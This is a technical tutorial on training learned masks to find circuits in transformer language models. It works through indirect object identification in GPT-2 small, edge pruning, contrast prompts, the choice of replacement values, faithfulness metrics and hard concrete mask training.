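# Learned masks for interpreting large language models: making them scale and checking them without a known answer

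## What a learned mask is and what changes when the model is large

A learned mask is a tool for finding which parts of a trained neural network produce a particular behaviour. It has one number for each part. Researchers keep the network's weights fixed, train these numbers between 0 and 1, and then round them. A 1 keeps the part, and a 0 replaces its output with something uninformative. Training penalises each part the mask keeps and any change in the network's behaviour. If training succeeds, the mask keeps a small set of parts that is enough to produce the behaviour on its own.

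The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a network does by describing its internal computations. Researchers developed it on small language models, where they could compare the result with a mechanism that someone had already traced by hand. In a large language model, usually no one has traced the mechanism, and training the mask takes much more compute.

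### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. For each token position it keeps a long vector of numbers, the residual stream, which starts as an encoding of the token and its place in the text. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. At any depth, the residual stream is therefore the starting vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), counts this additive structure among the main reasons why transformers are easy to break down into parts.

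Two kinds of component write to the stream. Attention heads move information between positions. A head compares a "query" computed at one position with "keys" computed at the positions before it, then copies a weighted mix of "values" from the positions that match. MLP layers work on each position separately. They expand the vector into a larger set of units, called neurons, apply a nonlinear function to each one, and project the result back down. Much of this literature relies on GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads in all.

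A mask can cover heads, whole MLP layers or single neurons. Masking single neurons gives the most detail, but one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Models also sometimes store a concept along a direction in activation space, which usually spans many neurons. Switching individual neurons on and off is a poor way to isolate such a concept.

An experimenter can also mask the connections between components. The input to a component is a sum with one term for each earlier component, so one term can be changed while the others stay as they are. Each term is called an edge. Masking an edge removes an earlier component's output from the input of only one later component, whereas masking a head removes its output from the inputs of all later components. With components as nodes and edges as arrows from earlier to later ones, the model becomes a computation graph. The arrows can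 skip layers, so a head in layer 2 can feed a head in layer 9 directly. Researchers choose how fine to make the graph. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) gives queries, keys and values separate nodes, which yields about 32,000 edges for GPT-2 small.

### The running example: Mary, John and a drink

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small continues an unfinished sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right next word is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). Across 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The usual measure is the logit difference, the model's raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the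 wrong one. It averaged 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the right name.

Finding the parts that matter requires a second prompt for comparison, called a contrast prompt. Changing one word of the original gives "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", and the right answer becomes "John". The two prompts share the grammar, the store and the drink, so any difference between the model's activations on them comes from the fact that decides the answer. Wang and colleagues used a variant with three unrelated names, so that no name occurs twice and neither of the first two is a better answer than the other.

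They also worked out by hand how the model does it. Some heads detect that a name has occurred before. A second group uses their output to steer later heads, called "name movers", away from the repeated name, and the name movers copy the remaining name to the output. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, and finding it took a long series of interventions. It has since become the standard reference circuit for automated methods.

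### A forward pass with a mask

Suppose the mask covers edges. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, run the model as follows:

1. Run it on the contrast prompt and store the output $\tilde{y}_j$ of every component $j$.
2. Run it on the original prompt, one component after another. Where component $i$ would normally receive the output $y_j$ of an earlier component, give it a blend of $y_j$ and $\tilde{y}_j$.

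The mask value $z_{ji}$ for the edge from $j$ to $i$ sets the proportions of the blend:

$$y_i = f_i\Big(z_{0i}\,y_0 + (1-z_{0i})\,\tilde{y}_0 + \sum_{j}\big(z_{ji}\,y_j + (1-z_{ji})\,\tilde{y}_j\big)\Big)$$

Here $f_i$ is whatever component $i$ computes, $y_0$ is the starting vector, and the sum runs over all the components upstream of $i$.

When every $z$ is 1, this is the ordinary model, which outputs "Mary". When every $z$ is 0, each component receives what it would have received on the contrast prompt, and the output is "John". A trained mask sets nearly all edges to 0, but the output is still "Mary", so the few edges at 1 are enough to carry the information that separates the two prompts. Fractional values are used only because the mask is trained by gradient descent, which has to adjust $z$ in small steps.

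A mask over heads works in the same way, with one number for all the edges that leave a head.

### Circuits, and three things to ask of them

A circuit is the set of components or edges that a mask keeps for one behaviour. To ablate a part means to replace its output with something uninformative and see what changes. The replacement may be zero, an average over many prompts, or the activation from a contrast prompt, as in the formula above. Wang and colleagues used averages because zeros gave noisy results. The noise may arise because later components depend on the average output of earlier ones as a kind of constant.

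Faithfulness measures how closely the model's output matches the original when everything outside the circuit is ablated. For the hand-made IOI circuit, this ablation lowered the logit difference from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit keeps 87% of the full model's logit difference.

To test completeness, we instead ablate the circuit, keep the rest of the model, and measure how much of the behaviour disappears. Suppose a model has two identical mechanisms, either of which can produce the answer. A circuit containing only one of them is perfectly faithful but incomplete, because the other still produces the answer when the circuit is ablated. Wang and colleagues made the requirement stricter. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, removing $K$ from the circuit should have about the same effect as removing $K$ from the whole model.

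Minimality requires that removing any part of the circuit hurts its performance. But removing one of two duplicate parts changes nothing, so the test lets the researcher ablate some other parts first and then check whether removing the part in question makes a difference. All 26 heads passed, though some contributed only about 1% of the original logit difference.

The duplicated mechanism has been observed in a real model. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers at once, they expected the behaviour to collapse, but the logit difference dropped by only 5% because other heads, which they named backup name movers, had taken over. A naive circuit without these backups had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, so on faithfulness alone it looks better than the full circuit. Removing whole classes of heads quickly showed that it was incomplete. A greedy search for the worst subset $K$ also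 found cases where the full circuit and the model differed by 3.09, which is most of the original score.

### From masked words to masked edges

The first masks in this line of work were applied to the input. In *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020) trained a small classifier to predict, from a model's internal states, which input tokens could be masked without changing the output. They replaced the masked tokens with a learned vector because zero may still carry information. They also applied the method to internal states.

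It also has the clearest example of what can go wrong, a small network that decides whether a sequence of digits contains more 8s than 1s. A search for the smallest sufficient input keeps a single 8 and discards the rest, because that 8 alone produces the same answer. But the network must count both digits to get nearly every test case right, as it does. De Cao and colleagues use the term hindsight bias for concluding that a network ignored an input because removing it doesn't change the answer.

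In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) moved the mask inside the model. To test whether BERT, an earlier transformer, already contained the means to do grammatical tasks, they trained masks that set some of its weights to zero, along with a small output layer. The masks covered weights singly or grouped into neurons or whole matrices. As a control, they did the same with a copy of BERT with randomly reset encoder layers. On dependency parsing, which links each word to the word it depends on, the masked model scored 86.9 with BERT's real weights and 54.3 with the reset encoder. On part-of-speech tagging, it scored 93.4 and 87.5. The reset model still did well at tagging because its word embeddings were intact and provide much of the information needed. A high tagging score alone therefore does not show that the trained encoder can do the task.

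Conmy and colleagues then searched for important edges without training anything. Their algorithm, ACDC, starts with the full graph and works backwards from the output, removing one edge at a time. A removal becomes permanent if it shifts the model's predictions by less than a threshold. On a task about years ("The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where the continuation has to exceed 17), ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 edges, all of which earlier manual work had found. Conmy and colleagues also adapted the masks of Cao and colleagues for the same purpose, dropping the output layer and using contrast activations instead of zeros. ACDC's greedy removal was better than these masks at recovering the reference circuits for IOI and the years task.

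Bhaskar and colleagues reversed that result in 2024 by training the masks on edges rather than components. With 200 IOI prompts and circuits of equal density, their method took 2,756 seconds and ACDC took 18,783. Its predictions were also much closer to the full model's (a divergence of 0.25 against 0.92, where 0 is a perfect match). Doubling the prompts to 400 doubled ACDC's running time but barely increased the mask's. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) also describes DiscoGP, a 2025 method by Yu and colleagues that masks both edges and weights.

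### Two difficulties with large models

The number of edges grows with the square of the number of components. CodeLlama-13B, a code-writing model with over 100 times the parameters of GPT-2 small, has 3,872,820 edges, and ACDC has to try them one at a time. It has about 120 times as many edges as GPT-2 small, and each trial takes about 100 times as much computation. Very roughly, a search that takes five hours on GPT-2 small would take seven years on a single GPU.

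A trained mask avoids this by adjusting all edges at once, but it needs more memory. An ordinary transformer needs only the running sum in its residual stream. With a mask, each component receives its own blend of earlier outputs instead of a shared sum, so the program must store each of those outputs separately. For CodeLlama-13B, Bhaskar and colleagues used 32 H100 GPUs for about 35 hours per run, while a run on GPT-2 small took one GPU about 45 minutes. The parts in these runs were only heads and MLP layers. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* points out that for a large learned dictionary of directions, the number of mask values grows with the square of the dictionary's size. The work also doesn't carry over from one behaviour to the next because, as *MechRL* (2026) notes, each mask starts from scratch.

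Money and engineering can help with a large model's size, but there is also no known mechanism to compare its mask with. Anyone who trains an IOI mask on GPT-2 small can check it against the heads that Wang and colleagues found, although Conmy and colleagues warn that circuits found by people probably include superfluous edges and miss important ones. CodeLlama-13B has no such reference. Bhaskar and colleagues had it evaluate expressions made of "True", "False", "and", "or" and "not", and found a circuit of 1,041 edges that came within three percentage points of the full model's accuracy. They could tentatively interpret one pair of heads in the CodeLlama circuits. Researchers can be certain of a mechanism when they plant it in a network themselves, but they have mostly done this in very small networks.

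The faithfulness score can't replace the missing comparison, because it only establishes that the circuit *can* produce the behaviour under one kind of ablation. The lone 8 and the naive IOI circuit could do that too. Yet according to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), methods that rank edges commonly define the circuit as the smallest set that reaches a target score, generally 80% or more. A high score is especially weak evidence for a trained mask, because training searches an enormous number of subsets for one that scores well. Conmy and colleagues found that component masks could to some extent fit even networks whose trained weights had been reset, particularly when the replacement values were zeros. Trained networks still scored clearly better, so the score is somewhat informative. Bhaskar and colleagues concede that even a perfectly faithful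 circuit can misrepresent what the full model computes.

Recent work suggests that the faithfulness score is unreliable even for choosing between two candidate circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of the same size from the same discovery method and finds pairs in which the more faithful circuit does worse on held-out prompts. In one group of these misranked pairs, with zeros as replacement values, choosing the higher-scoring circuit lowered performance by an average of 11.75 percentage points. That average covers only pairs where the score chose wrongly, so it doesn't show how often this happens. On IOI, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that different combinations of method and metric find different subsets of the known heads, and that no combination finds them all. We can tell that these subsets are incomplete only because Wang and colleagues had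 already identified the heads by hand.

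## Specifying the behaviour, the contrast prompts and the replacement values

To train a mask on a behaviour such as identifying the indirect object, researchers have to choose a set of prompts, usually with a contrast prompt for each, a score for the output, and a value to replace whatever the mask switches off. Changing any of these can change the resulting circuit, even though the model is the same.

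### Prompts and answer tokens

The model has to be able to do the task, or there is no behaviour for a circuit to explain. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tested GPT-2 small on addition and on entity binding, where a prompt might be "The rose is in box C, the key is in box D. Box D contains the". GPT-2 small got none of the sums right and at most 54.6% of the entity-binding prompts, so the study excluded it from both tasks.

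Scoring is easiest when the answer is a single token. The same study ran the addition task only on Llama-3.1-8B, because the tokenizers of its other two models split most two- and three-digit numbers into pieces. If several answers are right, we can score them as a group. For the task about years, Bhaskar and colleagues added up the probabilities of all two-digit continuations above the starting year and subtracted the probabilities of all those below it.

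### What to change in the contrast prompt

A contrast prompt should change little more than the deciding fact. It should also have the same number of tokens as the original, because the replacement for each position comes from the same position in the contrast prompt. For entity binding, *Data-driven Circuit Discovery* keeps the list of objects and changes only the box in the question. For a repeated sequence of names, it changes every repetition of the names that indicate the answer, because changing only the last repetition would leave the pattern intact earlier in the prompt.

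A prompt often contains more than one fact that could be changed to make a contrast prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, ran GPT-2 small on IOI contrast prompts and restored one head at a time to its activation from the original prompt. When they had changed only the repeated name, they detected at most one of the three main name movers. When they changed the first two names instead, they found all three with almost every variant of the technique. They suspect that changing the repeated name shows where the model works out which name (or which position) to copy, while changing the first two shows where it handles the names themselves. They recommend trying several changes where the task allows it. They didn't train masks, but the result of training a mask with replacement values from contrast prompts also depends on which fact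 was changed.

Another way to destroy information is to add large random noise to the embeddings of the key tokens. This needs no second prompt, but it can put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. On ordinary IOI prompts, the name movers give 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. After the names are swapped, they behave the same way with the roles reversed, but under noise they give 0.26 of their attention to one name and 0.21 to the other. Zhang and Nanda then restored the heads that steer the name movers, which recovered the full logit difference after a swap but only about half of it under noise. Zhang and Nanda therefore prefer swaps wherever a suitable word exists.

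### Three scores

KL divergence compares the circuit's full list of next-token probabilities with the whole model's:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{full}}\,\|\,P_C)=\sum_t P_{\text{full}}(t)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{full}}(t)}{P_C(t)}$$

The sum runs over all tokens $t$ in the vocabulary, and researchers average the result over prompts. KL divergence compares the masked model's predictions with the full model's predictions rather than the correct answers. Some components make a model worse at a given task, perhaps because they help elsewhere. A mask trained on correct answers can drop these components, and the resulting circuit can then outperform the model it is supposed to explain. Li and Janson (2024) point out in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that no circuit can beat the full model at matching the full model, so training a mask on KL divergence favours keeping such components.

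The logit difference looks at only two tokens:

$$m=\text{logit}(\text{Mary})-\text{logit}(\text{John})$$

A head that raises the score of every name equally has no effect on $m$, which is useful for studying how the model chooses between names. The drawback is that $m$ can stay the same while some third word becomes the top prediction.

Plain probability is a worse choice because it can hide heads that lower the score of the right answer. GPT-2 small has two such heads, called "negative name movers". When Zhang and Nanda changed the repeated name, the model gave the originally correct name a probability of only 0.03. Restoring one of these heads could therefore lower it by at most 0.03, which is why they missed one of the two. When they used three unrelated names instead, the probability was 0.0005 and they missed both, although the logit difference still revealed them.

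The third score, the recovered share, puts $m$ on a common scale:

$$\text{recovered share}=\frac{m(C)-m(\text{empty})}{m(\text{full})-m(\text{empty})}$$

Here $m(C)$ is the score of the circuit with everything else ablated, $m(\text{full})$ is the whole model's score, and $m(\text{empty})$ is the score with every component ablated. If the replacement values come from contrast prompts, $m(\text{empty})$ is simply the model's score on the contrast prompt, still measured as Mary minus John. The share is 1 when the circuit matches the full model. It can exceed 1 or fall below 0. (The 87% for the hand-made IOI circuit is a simpler ratio, $m(C)/m(\text{full})$, with no baseline subtracted.)

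Dividing by the full model's effect, $m(\text{full})-m(\text{empty})$, can give extreme shares on single prompts. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) describes a subject-verb agreement prompt on which a circuit of 31 edges came within 0.27 of the ideal share of 1, while larger circuits missed it by as much as 80. Such extreme values mostly came from prompts where the full model's effect was close to zero, even though the actual gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts. It is therefore safer to average the numerator and the denominator over all prompts before dividing than to average the shares.

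### A worked example

Suppose three components contribute directly to the logit difference, and their contributions simply add up.

| Component | Original prompt | Contrast prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | −3.0 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total | 4.2 | −2.0 |

Suppose the circuit keeps only A. With activations from the contrast prompt as replacement values, the circuit scores 3.0 + 0.8 + 0.2 = 4.0 and the empty circuit scores −2.0, so the recovered share is (4.0 + 2.0) / (4.2 + 2.0) = 0.97. With zeros as replacement values, the circuit scores 3.0 and the empty circuit scores 0, so the recovered share is 3.0 / 4.2 = 0.71.

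Both numbers are correct. The one from contrast activations measures how much of the *change* between the two prompts passes through A, which is nearly all of it. The one from zeros measures how much of the *total* on the original prompt comes from A. B and C mostly add a fixed amount in favour of "Mary" whichever name is repeated, perhaps because "Mary" comes first in both prompts. B alone recovers 0.24 with zeros and only 0.03 with contrast activations. B is therefore needed to explain why "Mary" scores 4.2, but not to explain how the model tells the two prompts apart.

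Replacing each component with its average over the two prompts again gives 3.0 / 3.1 = 0.97, because averages also preserve the fixed contributions.

### What each replacement removes and leaves in

In a real network the contributions don't simply add up, because later components respond to the replacement value. Li and Janson separate two kinds of damage. *Deletion* removes the information that the component carried about the prompt. *Spoofing* inserts wrong information, which makes the model treat the prompt as a different one or leaves it with contradictory signals. Suppose a model relies on one component to choose between two answers. If we only delete that component's information, the model should give each answer a probability of 0.5, and the resulting KL divergence of log 2, or about 0.69, measures how much the missing information mattered. If we instead insert the component's value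 from a prompt with the other answer, the model gives the wrong answer a probability of 1, and this spoofing makes the divergence infinite.

| Replacement value | What it removes | What it leaves in or adds |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Everything, including the component's constant part | Possibly a value that later components never normally receive |
| Mean over the prompts | Whatever varies from prompt to prompt | Whatever the prompts share, such as a common template |
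| Activation from a random prompt | Information about the current prompt | Information about an unrelated prompt |
| Activation from the contrast prompt | The fact that decides the answer | Everything the two prompts share, plus evidence for the other answer |
| Optimal constant | Whatever varies from prompt to prompt | The constant that does the least damage |

If the contrast prompt also contains "Mary and John", even the ablated components carry the information that these are the two candidates. The circuit then doesn't need the components that find the names, so a small circuit may look more self-sufficient than it is.

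The last row is Li and Janson's proposal, optimal ablation. For a component $A$, they choose the constant

$$a^*=\arg\min_a\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{full}}(x)\,\|\,P_{A\leftarrow a}(x)\big)\Big]$$

where $P_{A\leftarrow a}(x)$ is the model's prediction on prompt $x$ with $A$'s output fixed at $a$. No other replacement that is independent of the prompt can do less damage on average. A random replacement, for instance, is a mixture of constants, and the average damage of a mixture can't be lower than that of its best member. If everything after $A$ were linear and the loss were squared error, $a^*$ would be the ordinary mean. In practice Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

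For the median component of GPT-2 small on IOI, replacement with the optimal constant did 11% as much damage as replacement with zero, 33% as much as with the mean and 18% as much as with activations from a random prompt. It did 89% as much damage as replacement with contrast activations, so a well-matched contrast prompt avoids most spoofing. The choice of replacement value also changes which components rank as important. The advantage over contrast activations was larger for whole circuits. At 1,000 edges, the best circuit with optimal constants had a KL divergence 32% below the best one with contrast activations and 62% below the best one with means.

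A lower divergence doesn't necessarily give better evidence about the model, though, because the constants are extra trained numbers. Li and Janson acknowledge that the constants may bring out a mechanism the model doesn't normally use for the task. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks, since spare mechanisms would waste capacity, but the backup name movers in GPT-2 small are already close to being a spare mechanism. Li and Janson also argue that the hand-made IOI circuit looks nearly optimal for its size only under their method, but this supports the method only if the hand-made circuit is right.

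Contrast activations are the natural choice when the question is about one specific fact and a matching prompt exists. Otherwise, optimal constants are a reasonable default, with means as a check that takes less compute. If a circuit works under only one of these replacements, the result depends on the replacement as much as on the model.

### Do all the prompts use the same mechanism?

Edge-ranking methods first average each edge's score over the whole dataset, which assumes that the model solves every prompt in the same way. A trained mask relies on the same assumption, because the same mask values apply to every prompt.

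*Data-driven Circuit Discovery* first tested what happens when the assumption is false. It mixed addition and entity-binding prompts half and half, then looked for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B containing 5% of the edges. These are the recovered shares on held-out prompts:

| Circuit found on | Addition | Entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
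| Both, half and half | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each separate circuit is useless on the other's task, but the mixed circuit does well on both. The mixed circuit is largely the two separate circuits combined, though you cannot tell this from its score. Of its edges, 28% appear in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither.

The study then tested whether this also happens within one task. It used 32 variants of four tasks, which differed in wording, difficulty or the kind of names, and found a circuit for each variant a model could handle. It tested these circuits on other variants of the same task. A transfer counted as a failure if the circuit scored lower than the other variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain. Across three models and 136 pairs of variants, circuits transferred in both directions for 43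 pairs, in only one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. In one case, the circuit for questions about the first object in a list scored 0.93 on its own prompts and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

The seven pairs that failed to transfer in either direction are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. A one-way transfer is harder to interpret, because one mechanism may include the other. Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals are weak evidence about tasks in general. All nine pairs for completing repeated sequences transferred both ways. In GPT-2 small, Wu and colleagues found two groups of subject-verb templates whose circuits shared almost no edges. They make the stronger argument that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because no one can list all its possible wordings.

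*Data-driven Circuit Discovery* addresses this by computing edge scores for each prompt, clustering prompts with similar scores and finding one circuit per cluster. This cleanly separated prompts from different tasks. It also put the variants from the seven two-way failures into largely separate clusters, although only four of these pairs then showed a clear split in which circuit worked on which prompts. For the other 129 pairs, the clusters were not consistently better than random groups. Clustering can suggest where to look for a second mechanism, but the transfer test is still needed to check it. For masks, this means training one mask per template and pooling only the templates whose masks work on each other's prompts.

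### Splitting the data

Bhaskar and colleagues note that earlier studies scored their circuits on the same prompts they had used to find them. Their own study used separate sets, which for IOI contained 200 prompts for training the mask, 200 for validation and 36,084 for testing. Validation prompts are for choosing settings, such as how heavily to penalise each part the mask keeps. Optimal constants should also be fitted on the training prompts, since they are as easy to overfit as the mask.

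If the prompts come from templates, a random split produces a test set with new names in familiar sentences, so a circuit that works only for those sentences will pass. Holding out entire templates is a harder test, and the transfer failures above suggest that many circuits would do worse on it.

### When there is no contrast prompt or single answer

Large models also make up facts, ignore instructions or answer in the wrong language. These behaviours can span many tokens, and Li and Janson warn that it may be difficult or impossible to build suitable contrast prompts for general behaviours.

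Sometimes it is still enough to replace activations at one position. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) studies translation with prompts that always end in a label for the target language. It replaces activations only at that last position, so the source sentences don't need to match word for word, and it scores the probability of a reference translation. It also inserts activations from an unrelated sentence. If these work equally well, the activations carry a general instruction about the task, not the content of the sentence.

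If no such position exists, the model's own answer can serve as the target. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) samples a response and looks for the components needed to recover it. For a mask, we can save a response $y$ of $T$ tokens to a prompt $x$, feed it back to the model and average the divergence over its tokens:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{full}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,P_C(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

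This needs neither a contrast prompt nor a correct answer if the replacement values are means or optimal constants. But most tokens in a long response are ordinary grammar, and the mask will keep the parts of the model that produce them. It's better to average only over the tokens where the behaviour appears, such as an invented name or date.

A contrast can also come from two runs of the same prompt. Sampling is random, so a model may answer correctly once and make something up the next time. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) copies activations between two such runs in both directions, then lets the model continue writing. Its controls test whether any activation from a correct answer, or any disturbance at all, would have the same effect.

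A program can check whether finished text follows instructions such as a word limit. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) generates new answers with altered activations and passes them to such a checker. It alters activations only while the model reads the prompt, because otherwise the stored values would also overwrite the activations at every new token. A pass-or-fail verdict has no gradient, so it can't directly train a mask by gradient descent. It can still test a mask trained on the averaged divergence, and it measures the behaviour people care about.

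The narrowest option is to explain the model's answer to a single prompt. It still helps to use several wordings of that prompt, because *Query Circuits* (2025) finds that the circuit found from the original prompt can fail to reproduce the answer while circuits found from paraphrases succeed. Choosing the best of these circuits is one more search, so the chosen circuit should also be tested on paraphrases that weren't used to choose it.

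## Training a mask over heads, neurons or edges

Once we have chosen the prompts, the score and the replacement values, we still have to decide which parts of the model to keep. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small alone allow $2^{144}$ choices, or about $10^{43}$, which is too many to try. To use gradient descent, which can adjust thousands of parts at once, we let mask values be fractional during training and make them 0 or 1 only at the end.

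### Making the choice trainable

*Learning Sparse Neural Networks through $L_0$ Regularization* (Louizos, Welling and Kingma, 2017) introduced the usual method as a way to remove weights from a network during ordinary training. Researchers looking for circuits instead freeze the weights and train only the mask.

Each part gets one trainable number, $\log\alpha$. A high value means "probably keep" and a low value means "probably drop". The simplest approach would be to squash this number into the range from 0 to 1 and use the result as the mask. But Li and Janson point out that masks trained this way can get stuck partway, so the recipe adds random noise at every training step. This is the formula as Bhaskar and colleagues print it for Edge Pruning, their method for masking edges:

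$$u\sim\text{Uniform}(\epsilon,\,1-\epsilon)$$

$$s=\sigma\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\log\tfrac{u}{1-u}+\log\alpha\Big)$$

$$\tilde s=s\,(r-l)+l,\qquad z=\min(1,\max(0,\tilde s))$$

Here $u$ is the random draw, $\epsilon=10^{-6}$ keeps the logarithm finite, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The factor $1/\beta=2/3$ sets the strength of the noise. A sigmoid never reaches 0 or 1, so the last line stretches its output to the range from $l=-0.1$ to $r=1.1$, then sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. As a result, $z$ is exactly 0 when $s$ is below 1/12 and exactly 1 when $s$ is above 11/12. The distribution of $z$ is called hard concrete.

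Suppose the draw is $u=0.3$. The noise term is then $\tfrac{2}{3}\log(0.3/0.7)=-0.565$, and three different values of $\log\alpha$ give these masks:

| $\log\alpha$ | $s$ | $\tilde s$ | Mask $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.607 | 0.629 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.919 | 1.003 | 1 |
| −3 | 0.028 | −0.067 | 0 |

The masks for the parts with $\log\alpha$ at 3 and −3 are close to decided, but the mask for the part at 1 changes a lot from draw to draw. With $u=0.95$, that mask would be 1.

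Louizos and colleagues put the temperature $\beta$ somewhere else. They divide the noise and $\log\alpha$ by it together:

$$s=\sigma\Big(\big(\log\tfrac{u}{1-u}+\log\alpha\big)/\beta\Big)$$

If we apply the same factor of 2/3 to both terms, the first mask in the table is 0.53 instead of 0.63. The idea barely changes, but a value of $\log\alpha$ from one program doesn't mean the same thing in another, and the penalty has to match the version in use.

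### Charging for each part

Without a penalty, the best mask keeps everything. Adding up the mask values and penalising the sum would be easy, but it would also push down the values of parts the circuit needs. Louizos and colleagues instead penalise the *number* of parts that aren't exactly zero, whatever their size. This count has no useful gradient, but its average over the noise does. For the Edge Pruning version of the formula, the probability that a mask is above zero works out to

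$$P(z>0)=\sigma\Big(\beta\big(\log\alpha+\log\tfrac{r}{-l}\big)\Big)$$

With $\beta=1.5$ and $r/(-l)=11$, this probability is 0.99 for $\log\alpha=1$ and 0.29 for $\log\alpha=-3$. Louizos and colleagues multiply only the second term inside the bracket by $\beta$. The probabilities for all parts sum to the expected number of parts kept. The training loss is the KL divergence from the full model plus a weight $\lambda$ times this expected number.

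Suppose two edges carry the same signal, and the model needs one full copy of it. Two half-open edges deliver as much as one open edge, so a penalty on the sum of the mask values would not favour either solution. The counting penalty favours opening one edge and closing the other. It is 0.97 per edge, or 1.95 in total, when both edges are at $\log\alpha=0$, and almost exactly 1 in total when one is at 3 and the other at −6.

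The same formulas work for heads, neurons and edges. To mask a whole head, we give all its weights one shared mask value. When parts differ in size, we have to decide whether to count weights or parts. Louizos and colleagues multiply each group's probability of being kept by the number of weights in the group, so a large group adds more to the penalty. For an explanation that people have to read, counting each head or MLP layer once may make more sense.

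### An alternative that uses only zeros and ones

The hard concrete mask often takes fractional values during training, so the model runs in a state that the final circuit will never be in. The Gumbel-sigmoid mask with straight-through gradients avoids this. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, use it in DiscoGP, their method for masking weights and edges together:

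$$s=\sigma\left(\frac{\ell-\log\frac{\log U_1}{\log U_2}}{\tau}\right),\qquad m=\big[\mathbb{1}_{s>0.5}-s\big]_{\text{detach}}+s$$

$U_1$ and $U_2$ are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, $\ell$ is the trainable number and $\tau$ is the temperature. The noise has the same distribution as the noise in the hard concrete formula, although it is written differently.

The treatment of $s$ differs. In the forward pass, the two copies of $s$ in the second formula cancel, so the mask $m$ is exactly 0 or 1. In the backward pass, "detach" makes the program treat the bracket as a constant, so the gradient of $m$ is the gradient of $s$. If $\ell=1$, $\tau=1$ and the noise is −0.847 (the unscaled noise for $u=0.3$ above), then $s=0.54$. The model runs with the part fully on, but training adjusts $\ell$ as if the mask had been 0.54.

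The mask is 1 with probability $\sigma(\ell)$ at any temperature, which makes the penalty simple. But the gradient is that of a slightly different function from the one the model computed, and Louizos and colleagues rejected straight-through gradients because of this bias. Hard concrete masks have correct gradients for the noisy model, though they need a separate rounding step that can change the result.

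### Edge Pruning, step by step

Edge Pruning combines hard concrete masks with the blended forward pass from the Mary and John example. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw noise and compute a mask value for every edge and every component. Multiply each edge's value by the value of the component it comes from, to get $\tilde z_{ji}=z_{ji}\,z_j$.
2. Run the blended forward pass on a batch of prompts, with $\tilde z_{ji}$ as the mask value of each edge.
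3. Compute the KL divergence from the full model's predictions and add a term for sparsity, the share of edges removed.
4. Change every $\log\alpha$ to lower this total.

With a fixed penalty weight $\lambda$, you only learn how sparse the circuit is when training ends. Edge Pruning sets a target sparsity $t$ instead. If the current sparsity is $\rho$, the sparsity term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparsity}}=\lambda_1(t-\rho)+\lambda_2(t-\rho)^2$$

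This is a Lagrangian term, so training changes the masks to lower the loss and the multipliers $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to raise it. As long as the circuit has too many edges, both multipliers grow, which increases the pressure to remove edges.

The pull towards higher sparsity is $\lambda_1+2\lambda_2(t-\rho)$, where $\lambda_1$ comes from the linear part. Without $\lambda_1$, the pull would fade as the gap closed, and sparsity could settle slightly below the target, where the pull balances the damage to the predictions. Including $\lambda_1$ makes the pull keep growing for as long as a gap remains. Bhaskar and colleagues add that the linear part lets the masks overshoot the target, so they don't trail behind it by a constant amount throughout training.

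At first they used only edge masks, but training had trouble reaching high sparsity. The component masks in step 1 fixed this. In GPT-2 small, a head in the first layer has 409 outgoing edges: three to each of the 132 heads in later layers, one to each of the 12 MLP layers, and one to the output. With edge masks alone, training has to close all 409 separately to remove a head that is useless for the task. One component mask can close them together. It can't restore an edge that the edge masks have removed, so in the paper's main text the sparsity term applies only to the edge masks. The appendix also lists target sparsities of about 0.7 for the components in the GPT-2 runs, which anyone repeating the work would need.

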